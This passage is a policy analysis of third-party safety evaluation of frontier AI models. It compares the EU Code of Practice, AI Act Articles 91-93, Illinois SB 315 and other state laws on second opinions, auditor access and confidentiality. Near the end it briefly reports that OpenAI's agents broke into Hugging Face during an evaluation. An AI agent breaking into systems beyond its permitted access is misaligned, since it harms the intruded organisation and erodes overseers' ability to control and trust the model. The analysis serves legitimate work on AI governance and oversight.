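### Is a developer bound to act on an adverse opinion?

When a company receives an adverse audit opinion or a disclaimer, lenders may refuse it credit and US securities regulators generally won't accept its accounts. An AI developer faces no comparable consequences unless a statute provides for them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised, in any published policy or agreement, to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because a second evaluator objects.

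Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's policy as leaving the power to stop a major advance in capability with the company's officers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. An adverse opinion should therefore reach people who can act on it but are not required to.

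Developers may reasonably refuse to be bound by a second evaluator's verdict, because evaluators make mistakes too. In the invented example, the second evaluator wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, and a binding verdict would block all of those. Developers could more easily accept a duty to answer the verdict. Listed companies in the United Kingdom already have a duty of this kind under their corporate governance code, which lets them depart from a provision if they explain why. A developer could likewise promise to state publicly, within 30 days of an adverse opinion, which objections it accepts, what it will change, and who decided to go ahead despite the remaining objections.

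## What do laws and official commitments require?

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't promised to act on a second evaluator's objections, but a law could require them to get a second evaluation and respond to it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order its own evaluation of a model that the developer has already assessed. The EU's code of practice and a new Illinois law require the developer to bring in an outside evaluator, but neither gives anyone the power to order a second evaluation.

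| | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | In force | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Who must be assessed | Companies that sign, with two exceptions | Any provider of a general-purpose model, if the AI Office has grounds to evaluate it | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What the assessor judges | How dangerous the model is | Compliance, or the danger itself | Compliance |
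| Who picks the assessor | The developer | The Commission | The developer |
| Earlier assessments it may see | Past test results "as appropriate" | The Commission can demand the developer's documents, but has no set rule for its experts | Unredacted versions of everything published under the Act |
| Who gets the report | The developer, and the AI Office if confidentiality allows | The Commission | The developer, then the public and the state with redactions |
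| Can anyone order a second opinion? | No | Yes | No |

### One outside evaluator under the EU Code

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that the models could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

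Before a signatory releases such a model, both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators have to test it. The company can skip the outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company makes that comparison itself, using benchmark scores, the ways each model could cause harm, and any known differences between them. It then has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

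The earlier model used for comparison may be one that no outsider ever tested. A company can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published, provided it knows enough about that model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company's first assessment can therefore remove the need for an outside one. If the earlier model later turns out not to be a safe comparison, the company has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

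A company may also go without outside evaluators if it looked early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Only a few hundred people work full-time in the field, so companies may need this exception quite often.

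To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, have good information security, and promise to protect commercial secrets. These criteria don't address money or ownership, which the private standards for evaluators cover in detail.

The Code comes closest to a rule on sharing the first assessment in its list of what evaluators should receive, which includes "past model evaluation results, as appropriate" for the risk and the test method. This wording covers results but not the developer's reasoning or its employees' objections, and it sets no time for sharing them. A developer could follow the staged protocol without breaking the Code, but it could also decide that sharing its results isn't appropriate at all.

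The AI Office gets a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company must include any available reports by outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must also describe the access it gave them and the access it gave its own staff, so the AI Office can see whether the outside evaluators had weaker tools.

Two provisions weaken the requirement to give the AI Office outside evaluators' reports. The company only has to share these reports as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and it can write those obligations into the evaluator's contract. It may also send its own full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to include the outside evaluators' findings, so a model could be on sale for three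 weeks before the AI Office reads them.

Outside evaluators can provide something closer to a second opinion after release. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. The company sets the selection criteria, but it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

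These later evaluators have no right to see what the earlier ones found. They would mostly run new evaluations, and several could work separately, but they would start when the public is already using the model.

### When the Commission orders an evaluation

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents a developer has to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. METR had neither power when it sent Anthropic its checklist.

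*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office must first consult the board that represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds, neither of which obliges it to act. The first is to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the documents haven't settled that. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. The second ground allows a new judgement on whether a model is dangerous, even if the developer has followed every procedure.

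The procedural rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They allow far deeper access than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, which keeps the evaluators' questions private.

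To judge whether an expert is independent, the European Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and the expert's contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so the Commission would have to consider those ties if it wanted to appoint any of them in 2027. It could still appoint them, because the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission says that members of the scientific panel should be independent of every AI provider.

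The expert's previous evaluations for the Commission also count, presumably because someone who depends on the Commission for work may want to please it. Few of the private standards address the risk that an evaluator might be too close to a government.

The Commission finds experts through an open call and can keep a standing list, from which it may choose directly without drawing names at random. A developer can object to an expert in writing but can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

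The regulation leaves open whether the experts see the developer's assessment. The Commission will usually have it already, from the model report or an Article 91 request. The AI Office can also talk to the developer about its internal testing before asking for access to the model. The Commission could give its experts all of this information at the start, or require them to record a provisional view before seeing it.

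The developer's right to see the evidence against it is defined much more precisely. When the Commission sends preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, the developer gets every document cited in them, with other parties' secrets removed, and at least 21 days to reply. The developer can also name outside lawyers and technical experts, who can usually read the rest of the case file unredacted but may not share its contents with the developer. A similar arrangement could let a second safety evaluator read a first evaluator's confidential files.

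An evaluation by the Commission can also have consequences that developers have not agreed to by contract. In an urgent case, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence that the developer broke the Act. Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, even if the developer has obeyed the Act, and can also ask it to withdraw the model.

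### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

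The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk but doesn't set a minimum standard of safety. Suppose the developer in the invented hacking case had written a framework that calls for 120 attempts from outside a network, with a pass if none succeed. An auditor who found records of 120 failed attempts would report that the developer had complied. The framework doesn't mention stolen passwords, so the auditor would have no clear reason to ask about them.

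Section 10 could lead the auditor to look beyond the framework, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer claims that a model is very unlikely to break into a company's network, an auditor may have to examine the evidence to decide whether the claim is misleading, which would amount to a confirmatory review. No one will know whether auditors read their task this broadly until the first reports appear, and a cautious firm would probably stick to the framework.

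The EU Code requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether they have followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate for the risks. The adequacy assessment is more useful for safety, but companies can do both assessments themselves and need outside assurance only "as appropriate".

Illinois gives auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all materials that the developer published under the Act. Those materials include summaries of the developer's own risk assessments. They also include the previous year's audit report, which the developer must publish in redacted form. On a plain reading, a new auditor can therefore see its predecessor's full report, though no court has yet interpreted the provision.

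The new auditor has no express right to question its predecessor or read its working papers. The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and in accountancy those standards require a new auditor to question its predecessor. But the standards were written for financial accounts, and it's uncertain how much of them applies to AI audits.

Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets the developer's own report in full.

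The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Neither law penalizes a company just because an outside assessor thinks its model is unsafe.

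The Act's whistleblower protection covers employees who work on critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state, federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but not if they report it to an auditor. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. An employee in his position couldn't rely on this protection for what he told an auditor, although the state's general whistleblower law might still help.

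### New York, California and Washington

Illinois's frontier AI law follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". That comparison dates from the summer and may no longer hold for California, where the governor signed two more bills on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September.

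Apart from the audit, the Illinois Act requires little outside assessment. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report that accompanies each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

States also can't request a second assessment of incidents they never hear about. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The law mainly requires reports of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation.

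Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies, according to Goyal and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break the law, though it might be embarrassed.

A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's Act if the federal document requires equivalent independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. A voluntary accord wouldn't qualify, because it has no requirements. As described, the federal audit would be closer to a second judgement on safety than Illinois's own audit, which covers compliance with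 Section 10.

### Where the rules stop at one assessor

A yearly audit doesn't guarantee a second opinion, because an Illinois developer can hire the same firm every year. If it changes firms, it doesn't have to explain why. It could also approach several auditors and choose the most lenient, since the Act doesn't require it to disclose which others it approached. The EU Code is somewhat better on disclosure. A company that used three outside evaluators before release should send the AI Office any available reports from all three, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

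Those agreements also make it hard for a later evaluator to use an earlier one's work. Under the Code, an evaluator who needs confidential information must promise to protect it, and so can't share it with a second evaluator unless the developer agrees. The Commission can only partly overcome this, because Article 91 lets it demand information from the developer but not from the evaluator. It can't use that power to obtain notes or discarded runs that the developer never received.

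In Illinois, the developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies for security reasons. A second evaluator could therefore read all of the first auditor's conclusions but have no record of how the auditor reached them.
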